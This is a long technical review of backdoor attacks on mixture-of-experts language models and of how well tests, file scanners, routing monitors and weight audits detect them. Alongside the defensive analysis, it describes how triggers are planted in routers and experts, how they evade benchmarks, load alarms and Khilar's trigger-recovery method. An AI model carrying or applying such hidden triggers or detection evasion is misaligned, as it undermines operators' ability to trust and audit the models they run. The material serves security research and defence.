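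Large MoE models often need several graphics processors (GPUs), each holding some of the experts, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Every layer has to wait for the busiest GPU to finish, so expert parallelism works well only when the router spreads tokens fairly evenly. Zhang and colleagues chose target experts on the same GPU and altered the router to favour them whenever the input starts with a secret string.

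They measured the share of expert assignments that went to the target experts. An assignment is one token going to one expert, so each token in Mixtral produces two assignments per layer. The ranges in this table cover four collections of text.

| Model | Target experts per layer | Original router | Altered router, no trigger | Altered router, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 24.5% | 23.4–24.3% | 93.5–94.5% |
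| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.3% | 6.3–7.0% | 92.9–95.3% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 11.4% | 11.5–12.5% | 92.3–95.6% |

In all three models, the trigger switched nearly all routing to the target experts. Depending on the model and the text, between 87.5% and 93.8% of the layers sent at least 95% of their triggered assignments to those experts.

A router scores each token using only that token's own hidden state. Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens after the trigger, which are ordinary text. The unaltered attention layers must therefore carry a trace of the trigger into the hidden states of those tokens, and the altered router responds to that trace. This partly answers the question left open by the experiments on refusals. A weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state can be enough to tell triggered text from untriggered text, in many layers at once.

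Making the change depend on the trigger was the hard part. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mixtral's router simply to favour the target experts on triggered inputs, the router sent 100% of assignments to those experts with or without the trigger, which any operator would have noticed. Adding the standard training penalty for uneven routing made no difference. They needed a more elaborate method to get the separation shown in the table.

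The averages make the separation look cleaner than it is. The altered Mixtral became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text without the trigger. Since only the router had changed, some tokens in that text must have gone to different experts, or to the same experts with different weights. The share going to the target experts stayed almost constant, but it is a total over many tokens and can hide changes in how individual tokens were routed.

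### What the slowdown amounts to

Zhang and colleagues then ran the altered Mixtral on four GPUs using vLLM, with each GPU holding two experts from every layer. They compared triggered requests with ordinary ones that began with a neutral string of the same length, so the extra text does not explain the difference.

The 99th-percentile delay before the first token of a reply, which 99% of requests stay within, rose to 1.43 times normal. Throughput, the amount of work the server completes in a given time, fell to 0.86 times normal.

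These effects are much smaller than one might expect from the routing figures. With even routing, each of the four GPUs handles about a quarter of the expert work. The trigger raises one GPU's share to 94.5%, 3.8 times as much. Each layer would take 3.8 times as long only if expert computation took up all the time, but the server also spends time on attention, moving data between GPUs and other overheads. The overloaded GPU's average utilisation was only 50.4%, up from 45.7% under ordinary traffic.

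The paper also estimates that the overloaded GPU did 49 times as much expert work as another GPU. This is a fair measure of imbalance, but it greatly overstates the effect on a customer because the other GPU was nearly idle.

The test conditions also favour the attacker. All traffic in the triggered run contained the trigger, and an outsider who sends one request in ten would probably cause a much smaller slowdown. The attacker must also know which experts the operator puts on which GPU, and the operator must keep them there. Mixtral sends each token to two different experts, so if the two target experts were on separate GPUs, each GPU would receive at most about half of the assignments, plus its share of any that went to other experts.

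Load Hijack can be a serious nuisance to a server under the right conditions. It matters here mainly because it shows that router weights alone can store a secret condition and respond to it, in three model families and in models of up to 47 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such a router can make a model produce harmful text. Mixtral's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's, even with nearly all its tokens going through the same two experts in each layer. Drastic rerouting evidently leaves some abilities of some models almost unchanged, which fits the earlier point that a router can change the output only as far as the experts differ. Qwen1.5-MoE lost more than 7 points on each test, so Mixtral's experts may be unusually interchangeable. Neither result rules out that routing tokens to different experts would weaken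 refusals.

### A rule outside the weights

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* reports attack success rates of up to 100% for BadSwitch. The researchers tested it on QwenMoE, DeepSeekMoE and Google's Switch Transformer, using two classification tasks and two text-generation tasks.

BadSwitch starts from the observation that some experts respond much more strongly than others when a model learns from examples containing a trigger. The researchers identified the most responsive experts in each layer, then retrained the model so that the router could choose only among those experts for inputs with the trigger, and among all experts for other inputs. The permitted group was three times the number of experts that run for each token. DeepSeekMoE runs six of the 64 routed experts in a layer for each token, so a token in an input with the trigger could go to only 18 of them.

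An ordinary router, however, cannot store such a rule. It applies the same calculation to every token, and nothing in that calculation excludes 46 experts when a certain string is present. The paper's formula for the rule depends on whether an input belongs to the set of poisoned examples. The researchers know this during training, but once somebody else is running the model, separate code would have to recognise the trigger and restrict the router's choice.

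Load Hijack makes it plausible that a trained router could learn to imitate the rule, but an attacker would still have to show that the imitation works well enough to produce the planted answer.

In the re-test mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues ran an adapted BadSwitch without the rule, and the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 15.7%. This is strong evidence that the high published figures do not carry over to a checkpoint in ordinary serving software. But Wang and colleagues had to adapt the method and were comparing it with their own attack, so some of the shortfall may come from the adaptation.

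Only some attackers can use the rule. A redistributor who uploads only weights cannot rely on it, because an operator who loads them into vLLM will use vLLM's own routing code. The redistributor could ship custom code with the checkpoint, but a careful operator could refuse to run it. That code would also need a way to recognise the trigger, and a person can read code far more easily than a matrix of weights.

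The rule does not stop a company that both alters the model and runs it. This is the main scenario in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, in which a company offers a tool for writing reviews and secretly sells control over their tone. But such a company has many simpler ways to change what its customers see, such as adding a hidden instruction to each request, so the scenario is of little use for judging the risk from downloaded models.

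The paper also proposes using BadSwitch as a hidden mark of ownership. The owner of a stolen model could enter the trigger and show that the expected output appears. But a thief would presumably run the stolen weights with ordinary software, and Wang and colleagues found that the trigger seldom worked there.

### Related attacks on image models

Some image classifiers also use the MoE design, with a router that sends each small patch of a picture to one or more experts. BadPatches, a 2025 attack on these models, exploits this routing by adding visible patches to an image. The trigger acts through the input, as in BadMoE.

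Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, describe a more elaborate attack that depends on how busy the server is. Many image models limit how many tokens an expert can process in one pass, and tokens over the limit skip the expert. The limit is

$$C=\frac{N}{E}\,c_f$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch of images, $E$ is the number of experts and $c_f$ is an adjustable setting called the capacity factor.

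The researchers altered the experts in one early layer, along with the attention block before it, so that a bright square in the corner of an image makes the model output a chosen label. They then altered the experts in a later layer to cancel that effect. When enough tokens skip the later layer's experts, the cancellation fails and the backdoor appears. The researchers froze the routers in both layers.

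The experiments used two model designs and two sets of images. The attack success rate was between 76% and 87% at a batch size of 128 images, but stayed below 9% with 32 images or fewer, so a tester using small batches would see a model that seems harmless.

In Zou and colleagues' attack, large batches activate the backdoor because the attacker also supplies code that lowers the capacity factor for them. The paper presents batch size as the activating condition, but a larger batch does not use up an expert's capacity by itself, because the limit in the formula grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In their results with the batch size fixed at 64, lowering the capacity factor alone raised the success rate in one model from 4.5% to 87.0%.

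The supplied code also drops the tokens with the highest router scores first. With the usual order, the attack's success rate at the low capacity factor fell from 87.0% to 69.4% in one design and from 83.6% to 42.0% in the other. The attack therefore still partly works without the unusual order, if the operator adopts the low capacity factor. This makes it more practical than BadSwitch, because operators lower the capacity factor to save computation, and a setting that depends on load looks less suspicious than code that searches for a secret string.

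The attack may not transfer to language models. Zou and colleagues note that the software for running those models does not always allow the same control over capacity, and they leave attacks on language models to future work.

### What each study altered and achieved

| Attack | Study | Changes to the weights | Changes to code or settings | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Wang and colleagues | Two experts and the attention layers; router frozen | None | Planted behaviour on more than 98% of triggered inputs for most model-task pairs; 61.6% for Mixtral on tweets |
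| BadSwitch | *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* | Retraining that ties the trigger to selected experts | Restricted routing for triggered inputs | Planted behaviour on up to 100% of triggered inputs; 0% to 15.7% in the re-test with standard routing |
| Load Hijack | Zhang and colleagues | Router only | None | 92.3% to 95.6% of triggered assignments to the target experts; 1.43 times the delay and 0.86 times the throughput on Mixtral |
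| Capacity Overflow | Zou and colleagues | Experts in two layers and one attention block; routers frozen | Capacity factor and the order in which tokens are dropped | Chosen label on 76% to 87% of triggered images in large batches; below 9% in small ones |

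## Why ordinary tests and file scanners miss a planted backdoor

An operator who downloads a model will usually run benchmarks, try some prompts and scan the files for malware. Judging by the published measurements on Load Hijack and BadMoE, these checks would reveal little.

### Benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues tested their altered routers on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They also measured perplexity on web pages (C4) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table compares each original model with its altered version on inputs without the trigger.

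| Model | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 9.10 → 12.20 | 7.95 → 9.72 | 73.8% → 73.4% | 70.1% → 69.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 12.74 → 15.22 | 13.79 → 14.98 | 67.3% → 63.4% | 51.8% → 48.0% |
| OLMoE | 18.92 → 19.42 | 19.20 → 19.88 | 67.9% → 66.5% | 58.1% → 56.9% |

Mixtral lost 0.4 points on each accuracy test, or four questions in a thousand, which hardly anyone would notice. Qwen1.5-MoE lost nearly 4 points. An operator who had run the original model on the same tests might well ask why, but one who had only the altered model would just think it was slightly weak.

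BadMoE reduces accuracy even less. Wang and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a clean model given the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training data. Across three models and four classification datasets, the backdoored model was at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate. On short film reviews, an operator choosing by score would have picked the backdoored OLMoE, which averaged 97.4% against the clean model's 89.5%. The gap arose because the clean model's score varied widely between training runs.

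The backdoored OLMoE also kept most of its general abilities. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than the version without the backdoor, depending on the subject area. It solved 22 of 164 programming problems, compared with 24 for the version without the backdoor.

A benchmark can miss the backdoor even when it uses the altered experts heavily. Wang and colleagues tested this in OLMoE by altering two experts that the router seldom chose for chat instructions but chose more than any others for summarising dialogues, where they processed 72% and 55% of the tokens. The summaries were as good as the clean model's, and the trigger still worked on 499 of 500 chat prompts. This fits the earlier finding that the altered experts also need something the trigger produces in the hidden states.

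A redistributor can also raise the scores by fine-tuning the model to pass benchmarks. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that this is easy, so a good result on a well-known test is weak evidence about anything else.

### What perplexity adds

Perplexity is calculated from the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of $N$ tokens:

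$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\Big)$$

A perplexity of 9.10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 9.1 equally likely tokens. When Mixtral's perplexity rose to 12.20, the probability it typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) fell by about a quarter, from 11.0% to 8.2%.

A multiple-choice test can miss such a change because it records only which answer the model ranks highest. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the closest wrong answer 30%, and tampering changes these to 40% and 35%, the model still gets the question right. Perplexity reflects the loss of confidence at every token of a long text, so even small changes show up.

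It isn't always the more sensitive measure, though. OLMoE's perplexity rose by only about 3%, while its accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points.

The larger difficulty is knowing what the perplexity should be. The tampered Mixtral had a perplexity of 12.20 on C4, which was still better than the untouched Qwen1.5-MoE (12.74) or OLMoE (18.92), though the comparison is rough because the models split text into tokens differently. An auditor who measured 12.20 without a trusted reference would have no reason to suspect tampering.

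An auditor with a trusted reference model can easily see the rise in perplexity, but comparing the router weights directly is quicker and more precise. Perplexity would be most useful for checking a fine-tuned or quantized version, whose weights are expected to differ from the reference. The auditor then needs to know how much the fine-tuning or quantization alone would change perplexity, and that change can be large.

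*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared how much a planted backdoor and ordinary fine-tuning changed the predictions of GPT-2, a small older model. It measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Planting the backdoor produced a divergence of 0.926 on eight fixed prompts, while ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text produced 0.862. An auditor could not have told from the size of the change which model had the backdoor.

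A backdoor can also leave a far smaller trace than Load Hijack did. Tanveer planted one in Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On the same eight prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, and the average KL divergence was 0.000015. On text typical of what the original model writes, a divergence that small would raise a perplexity of 9.10 to about 9.1001.

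The Phi-2 result shows that an operator can't count on a planted backdoor to disturb ordinary predictions. But Phi-2 is not an MoE model, the planted output was one short fixed string, and eight prompts are a very small sample. The result therefore doesn't show that someone could make Load Hijack disturb predictions as little, since that attack has to redirect nearly every token in most layers.

### Trying ordinary prompts

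Testers can also look for the planted behaviour by sending the model many prompts and reading the replies. Wang and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that makes a model begin its reply with an insult. They used 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including chat prompts, programming problems, long documents and text in 15 languages. The insult appeared once in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, in response to a news item, and never in Mixtral or OLMoE.

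Zero misfires does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the backdoor misfires on a share $p$ of ordinary inputs, the chance of seeing no misfires in $n$ independent tries is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A tester who sees nothing in $n$ prompts can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below $3/n$:

| Prompts tried without a misfire | Misfire rate is probably below |
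|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 2,464 | 0.12% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Even a rate of 0.12% would mean about 1,200 misfires a day on a service that handles a million requests a day. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. Wang and colleagues caution that their low rates do not rule out accidental activation in other domains.

A backdoor that misfired in a news classifier would give the wrong topic, which is harder to recognise as a sign of tampering than an unexpected insult. The classifiers in these experiments already got 7% to 8% of news items wrong, so a few extra errors would attract no attention.

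A low misfire rate means the backdoor rarely activates by accident, but it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who knows the trigger. The attacker can simply type it in, and this backdoor then works 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Even 2,464 tests without the trigger reveal very little about what happens when someone uses it.

The clean originals of all three models also produced the insult 0 times, so for Mixtral and OLMoE this large test gave the same result with or without a backdoor. A careful attacker wants a low misfire rate because any accidental activation could lead someone to discover the backdoor.

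### Guessing the trigger

A tester could instead try to find the trigger by brute force. BadMoE's triggers are two tokens long, and a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, such as Mixtral, has about 1.02 billion possible two-token sequences (32,000 × 32,000). Trying 2,464 of them at random would cover 0.00024%.

At 100 prompts a second, trying every two-token sequence would take about 118 days. A well-funded auditor could split the work across many machines and find a two-token trigger sooner. But each extra token multiplies the work by 32,000, so trying all of the roughly 33 trillion three-token sequences at the same speed would take about 10,000 years. Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers worked about as well on news topics, so an attacker loses little effectiveness by using one.

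These figures apply when the tester would recognise the planted behaviour on sight and the trigger works in any surrounding text. If the backdoor affects only film reviews, the tester has to try each sequence in a film review.

The assumption that only the exact trigger works is often wrong. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with part of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the planted behaviour in two 7-billion-parameter models.

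If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, the tester needs only 32,000 prompts, which take about five minutes at 100 a second. A one-token trigger is also likely to occur by accident. In the 270-million-parameter model, a vertical bar alone activated the backdoor, and vertical bars are common in tables and code.

The billion-sequence figure therefore overstates the difficulty of finding some backdoors, perhaps by a great deal. It is unclear how far this applies to BadMoE, because these experiments used dense models, which have no router. BadMoE's trigger was chosen to reach particular experts, and a partial version might not reach them. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider searching the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern models, so specialised backdoor scanners first look for clues inside the model.

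Letting a model write freely is not a reliable way to expose a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text had anything to do with the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

### What file scanners examine

Malware scanners address a different danger, that a model file may run code when somebody opens it. This danger comes mainly from pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved objects. Some instructions can import and call a function, so an attacker can add instructions that run a command on the operator's computer before the model processes any tokens.

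Safetensors, a newer format, removes this danger by storing only the weights and their names and shapes, with no executable code.

Many publishers still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version alongside it, so an operator should check which one the software loads.

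Scanners for pickle files vary a lot in accuracy. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) found that a lack of warnings can also be misleading. The study tested three scanners on artificial files, grouping copies and variants together. ModelScan made no mistakes on the 67 groups it judged, but it failed to finish analyzing the other 78, including 48 malicious ones. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. An operator should therefore check that a scan finished before treating an empty report as a sign that a file is safe.

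Even a perfect file scanner would miss Load Hijack and BadMoE, because both attacks are entirely in the weights. An altered router can have the same name, shape and number format as the original. The scanner checks whether the file contains dangerous instructions, but it does not determine which experts the router's weights would select for a given input. Lan and colleagues state that scanning file formats cannot establish that a model has no backdoor in its weights. Microsoft also treats these as separate problems, with malware scanning as the first defence against tampered code and other methods for behaviour hidden in the weights.

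Safetensors has the same limit. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) put malicious behaviour into the weights of a model distributed in this format, and conclude that a model can be safe to load but malicious to run.

A checksum alone cannot rule out a backdoor. As Tanveer notes, it shows only that a file matches an expected value, so if the attacker supplies both the tampered file and the checksum, they will match.

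Controls on code help against BadSwitch and the full form of Capacity Overflow because both depend on custom code. But a model download with safetensors weights can still include code, since the repository can also contain Python files.

A scanner that searches for executable code is also unlikely to flag a settings file that changes routing by lowering the number of experts per token.

### Tests on different hardware

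An operator may also test a model on one kind of machine and run it on another. CertiK's demonstration *Weight2Shell* (November 2026) showed that identical weight files can behave harmlessly on one hardware platform and maliciously on another. An earlier paper, *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), traces similar effects to tiny numerical differences between processors, which people generally consider harmless. A clean result is therefore most informative when the test runs on the hardware and software the operator will use.

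### Careless tampering

Ordinary tests can still catch a less careful attacker. Wang and colleagues also used BadEdit, a method designed for dense models, to edit every routed expert in one layer. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Model and task | Honest fine-tuning | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, tweets | 86.3% | 39.2% |
| OLMoE, tweets | 85.2% | 39.3% |
| Mixtral, news topics | 91.7% | 31.8% |
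| OLMoE, news topics | 92.6% | 25.0% |

Random guessing among four news topics would achieve 25% accuracy. Anyone who tried either model on a page of examples would reject it. But on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, BadEdit lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of the four classification datasets. The backdoor was weaker in that model, working on 28% to 58% of triggered inputs, but that could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

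The first, simpler version of Load Hijack overloaded the target experts even without the trigger. An accuracy test might have missed this, but an ordinary check of the load on each GPU would have revealed it almost immediately.

Published attacks probably make ordinary tests look less effective than they are, because researchers design and select these attacks partly for their ability to pass such tests. A real attacker may lack the time or skill to do the same. But the extra work need not take long. Zhang and colleagues completed the full training procedure for their altered Mixtral router in 8.5 hours, including the stages that restored normal routing on ordinary inputs.

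## Inspecting weights, activations and routing statistics

An auditor who has the weights can record which experts process each token, measure how large the experts' outputs are, and compare the results with a trusted reference. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own backdoor.

### Comparing a backdoored Mixtral with a benign one

Wang and colleagues planted BadMoE in a Mixtral news classifier by altering experts 6 and 7 in layer 12, along with the attention layers. They fine-tuned a second copy of Mixtral the same way but without the poisoned examples. The auditor in this test has the original model but not the trigger, and must tell the two copies apart by how each differs from the original.

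They measured three differences:

- Router divergence is how far the router's probabilities for the experts have moved.
- Top-k drift is how much the experts' selection frequencies have changed.
- Output-norm drift is how much the size of the experts' outputs has changed.

They used 100 prompts to set an alarm level that about 5% of the benign copy's scores would exceed, then tested it on 200 other prompts. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the backdoored copy is higher than one from the benign copy. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

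| Measurement | AUROC | Prompts flagged, backdoored copy | Prompts flagged, benign copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router divergence | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Top-k drift | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Output-norm drift | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

Only the size of the experts' outputs was useful, and adding the other two measurements made it less so.

The percentages are shares of prompts, so an auditor who ran all 200 would see about 110 alarms on the backdoored copy and 2 on the benign one. The difference is very clear, but the test covered only one base model and one task, and both copies had the same training setup. Real fine-tuners use different data, learning rates and training lengths, and the test doesn't measure how often a benign model would also set off 110 alarms.

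Wang and colleagues froze the router in both copies, so routing could change only indirectly. It changed to a similar degree in both, but slightly more in the benign one, which is why router divergence scored below 0.5. The two routing results show that BadMoE disturbs routing no more than benign fine-tuning does, but not that the same audit would miss a tampered router, because neither copy had one.

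Router divergence can also miss a change in which experts are selected if it is calculated before the top-k cut. This audit uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For the expert swap in the earlier four-expert example, the divergence before the cut is only about 0.000008, while top-k drift would register the swap in full.

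The audit found the altered experts. Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by the change in their weights and by the change in their output size, and experts 6 and 7 were the top two in both rankings. This was an easy case because the fine-tuning had changed only those two. Full fine-tuning would have changed every expert.

Finding the changed experts also did not reveal what the changes were for. Across six settings, the median ratio of the backdoored model's weight change to its benign counterpart's was 1.001. The backdoored model had the larger change in only three settings, so judging by size would have been no better than chance.

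Wang and colleagues also used the combined score to look for triggered inputs as they arrived. It detected 9% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs, and its AUROC was 0.576. Grouping inputs by their hidden states worked reliably when at least 10% of the inputs contained the trigger, but failed when only 1% to 5% did.

### Counting how often each expert runs

A simpler check, which needs no reference, is to run some prompts and look for experts that run unusually often. To make the altered experts as easy as possible to find this way, Wang and colleagues put the trigger in all 800 of the film reviews they used, far more than a real user would see. The altered experts still ran less often than the median expert.

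If a two-token trigger changes only the routing of its own tokens, it can add at most 4 percentage points to the share of a 50-token prompt that an expert processes. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. An expert that normally processes 2% would reach at most 6% and still look idle.

Load Hijack should be much easier to see in such counts, because its trigger redirects nearly all the text that follows it. But the effect appears only when someone uses the trigger.

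### Watching the load on a running server

Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor designed for this situation. It counts the expert assignments that each GPU receives over a batch of 24 prompts. If there are $K$ GPUs and $s_r$ is the share that goes to GPU $r$, the skew is

$$r_{\text{skew}}=K\max_r s_r$$

The skew is 1 when the work is spread evenly and $K$ when one of the $K$ GPUs gets all of it. The alarm goes off above 1.3, which on four GPUs means the busiest one receives more than 32.5% of the assignments. The operator can run this check without the trigger or a trusted reference.

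In the altered Mixtral, the target GPU receives 23.4% of the assignments from ordinary text and 94.5% from triggered text. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the traffic contains the trigger, its share is therefore

$$s=0.234\,(1-\alpha)+0.945\,\alpha$$

The table compares this calculation with the measured results.

| Traffic with the trigger | Calculated share of target GPU | Calculated skew | Measured skew | Alarm |
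|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 1.22 | 1.21 | No |
| 20% | 37.6% | 1.50 | Above 1.3 | Yes |
| 30% | 44.7% | 1.79 | 1.80 | Yes |
| 100% | 94.5% | 3.78 | 3.78 | Yes |

Ordinary traffic had a skew of 1.04, which did not set off the monitor's alarm. By the formula, the alarm goes off once about 12.8% of traffic contains the trigger. If all prompts are equally long, an attacker could put three triggered prompts in each batch of 24 (a skew of 1.29) without setting off the alarm, but not four (1.41).

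This gap isn't very serious for an attack that only slows the server, because a few triggered requests do little damage. It would matter far more if someone used the same kind of switch to change what the model writes, since a single request could be enough to cause harm.

The monitor misses sparse triggers mainly because it pools many requests. Counting assignments separately for each request would probably work much better, because a triggered request sends about 94% of its assignments to one GPU. An operator could also measure each request's routing entropy, which is highest when assignments are spread evenly over the experts. The maximum in Mixtral is 2.08, and triggered text lowered the entropy to 0.96 across nearly all layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test either measure as an alarm. An attacker could respond by redirecting fewer tokens, but this would weaken the attack.

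The existing alarm might also be more sensitive on a bigger system. If 16 GPUs normally shared the work evenly and the trigger still sent 94.5% of assignments to one of them, the alarm would go off when about 2% of traffic contained the trigger. But ordinary traffic would probably be less even across 16 GPUs, so the operator might need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

### Searching for the planted text

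Most general backdoor scanners come from research on dense models. Wang and colleagues ran one such scanner, BAIT, on MoE models. BAIT tries to recover the planted output instead of the trigger. It tests different first tokens for a reply and looks for one that the model almost always follows with the same text, whatever the prompt. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.9 passes as clean.

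| Model and task | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, film reviews | 0.792 | 0.829 |
| Mixtral, news topics | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| Mixtral, chat | 0.714 | 0.797 |
| OLMoE, film reviews | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| OLMoE, news topics | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| OLMoE, chat | 0.863 | 0.775 |

BAIT missed all six backdoors. Lowering the threshold to 0.793 would separate all the backdoored Mixtral models from the clean ones, but only by about 0.001 on either side. The same threshold would flag two of the three clean OLMoE models and miss two of the three backdoored ones. In two of the three tasks, the planted output was a single ordinary label such as "Positive" or "Sports", which leaves very little for this kind of scanner to detect.

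The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. It makes the suspect model generate text under many settings, in the hope that the model will reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples. It then collects the strings that recur and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to change the model's output in a characteristic way and to draw an unusual amount of attention from other tokens.

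*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats this scanner as the standard that other methods have to meet. Using 510 combinations of settings, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. That rate would be too high for a hub but tolerable for a research team examining one model.

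The scanner has more difficulty with backdoors whose planted output varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The paper adds that the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

The bigger weakness is that the scanner relies on memorised text. In the Harry Potter experiment described earlier, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Tanveer built a simplified version of the scanner's first step and generated 39 texts from each of two backdoored models. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of the texts from a model trained on poisoned examples, but in none from a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly. The trigger did not appear in either set.

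BadMoE is trained on poisoned examples, so a model with this backdoor might leak some of them. Load Hijack plants no reply, so an auditor could only look for a leak of the trigger itself, and a router can memorise very little text.

### A scanner that never clears a model

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, prompts a model with rare and special tokens in various chat contexts. It checks the replies for dangerous requests, such as to run a program or download a file, but does not carry them out. It can work with or without a copy of the original model.

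On 22 test files, it labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean files, "suspicious". Tanveer had refined the rules using some of the same files, so the detection rate of four out of five is probably optimistic.

Neural Sentinel is therefore of little use for deciding which models to accept, but it can give an investigator concrete evidence. For instance, it found a token that made an altered Phi-4-mini output a request to open Notepad. It would be less helpful with BadMoE, because a wrong news topic or an insult is not a dangerous request and is not enough by itself for Neural Sentinel to label a model "backdoored".

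When the original model is available, Neural Sentinel also looks for rows of weights that changed much more than the others, flagging any that lie more than three standard deviations above the average. Tanveer applied this test to three altered versions of one Llama model:

| Version | Largest row change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Direct edit that plants a backdoor | 20.43 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 14.64 |
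| Benign fine-tuning | 14.08 |

The rule flags all three. As with BadMoE, the poisoned and benign fine-tunes are almost impossible to tell apart by size.

The same test is much better at catching a small direct edit. The altered Phi-2, whose predictions barely differed from the original's on eight prompts, had a row change of 226 standard deviations. Tanveer then tried to plant backdoors while keeping the changes inconspicuous, for example by holding every row below the alarm level. None of the nine completed attempts produced the planted text, though each ran for 2,000 or 5,000 steps and the ordinary Phi-2 backdoor needed only 300. The attempts left some strategies untested, such as an attack carried out in several rounds.

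### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model, five clean fine-tunes of it and one more as a reference. The fine-tunes can all come from a different task than the suspect's.

The idea is that training a model to respond to a certain token must change the matrices that process it. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the reference model, and let $x_k$ be the hidden state that token $k$ normally produces at that layer. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

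Used directly, this measurement mostly picks out tokens that any fine-tuning would affect. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 in their scores. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in clean models:

$$z_k=\frac{\lVert\Delta W x_k\rVert-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of the score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect, but normally scores 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is 1. If "ledger" scores only 4, but normally scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its $z$ is 8 and it ranks far higher.

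The method ranks tokens by their best $z$ in the first few layers and returns the top one. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, and for 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged.

Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. The first kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled those layers with harmless changes, which reduced the score to 0 of 16. Random noise was enough for the harmless changes and did not weaken the backdoor. The second penalised the method's measurement during training, which reduced the score to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength tried. That backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

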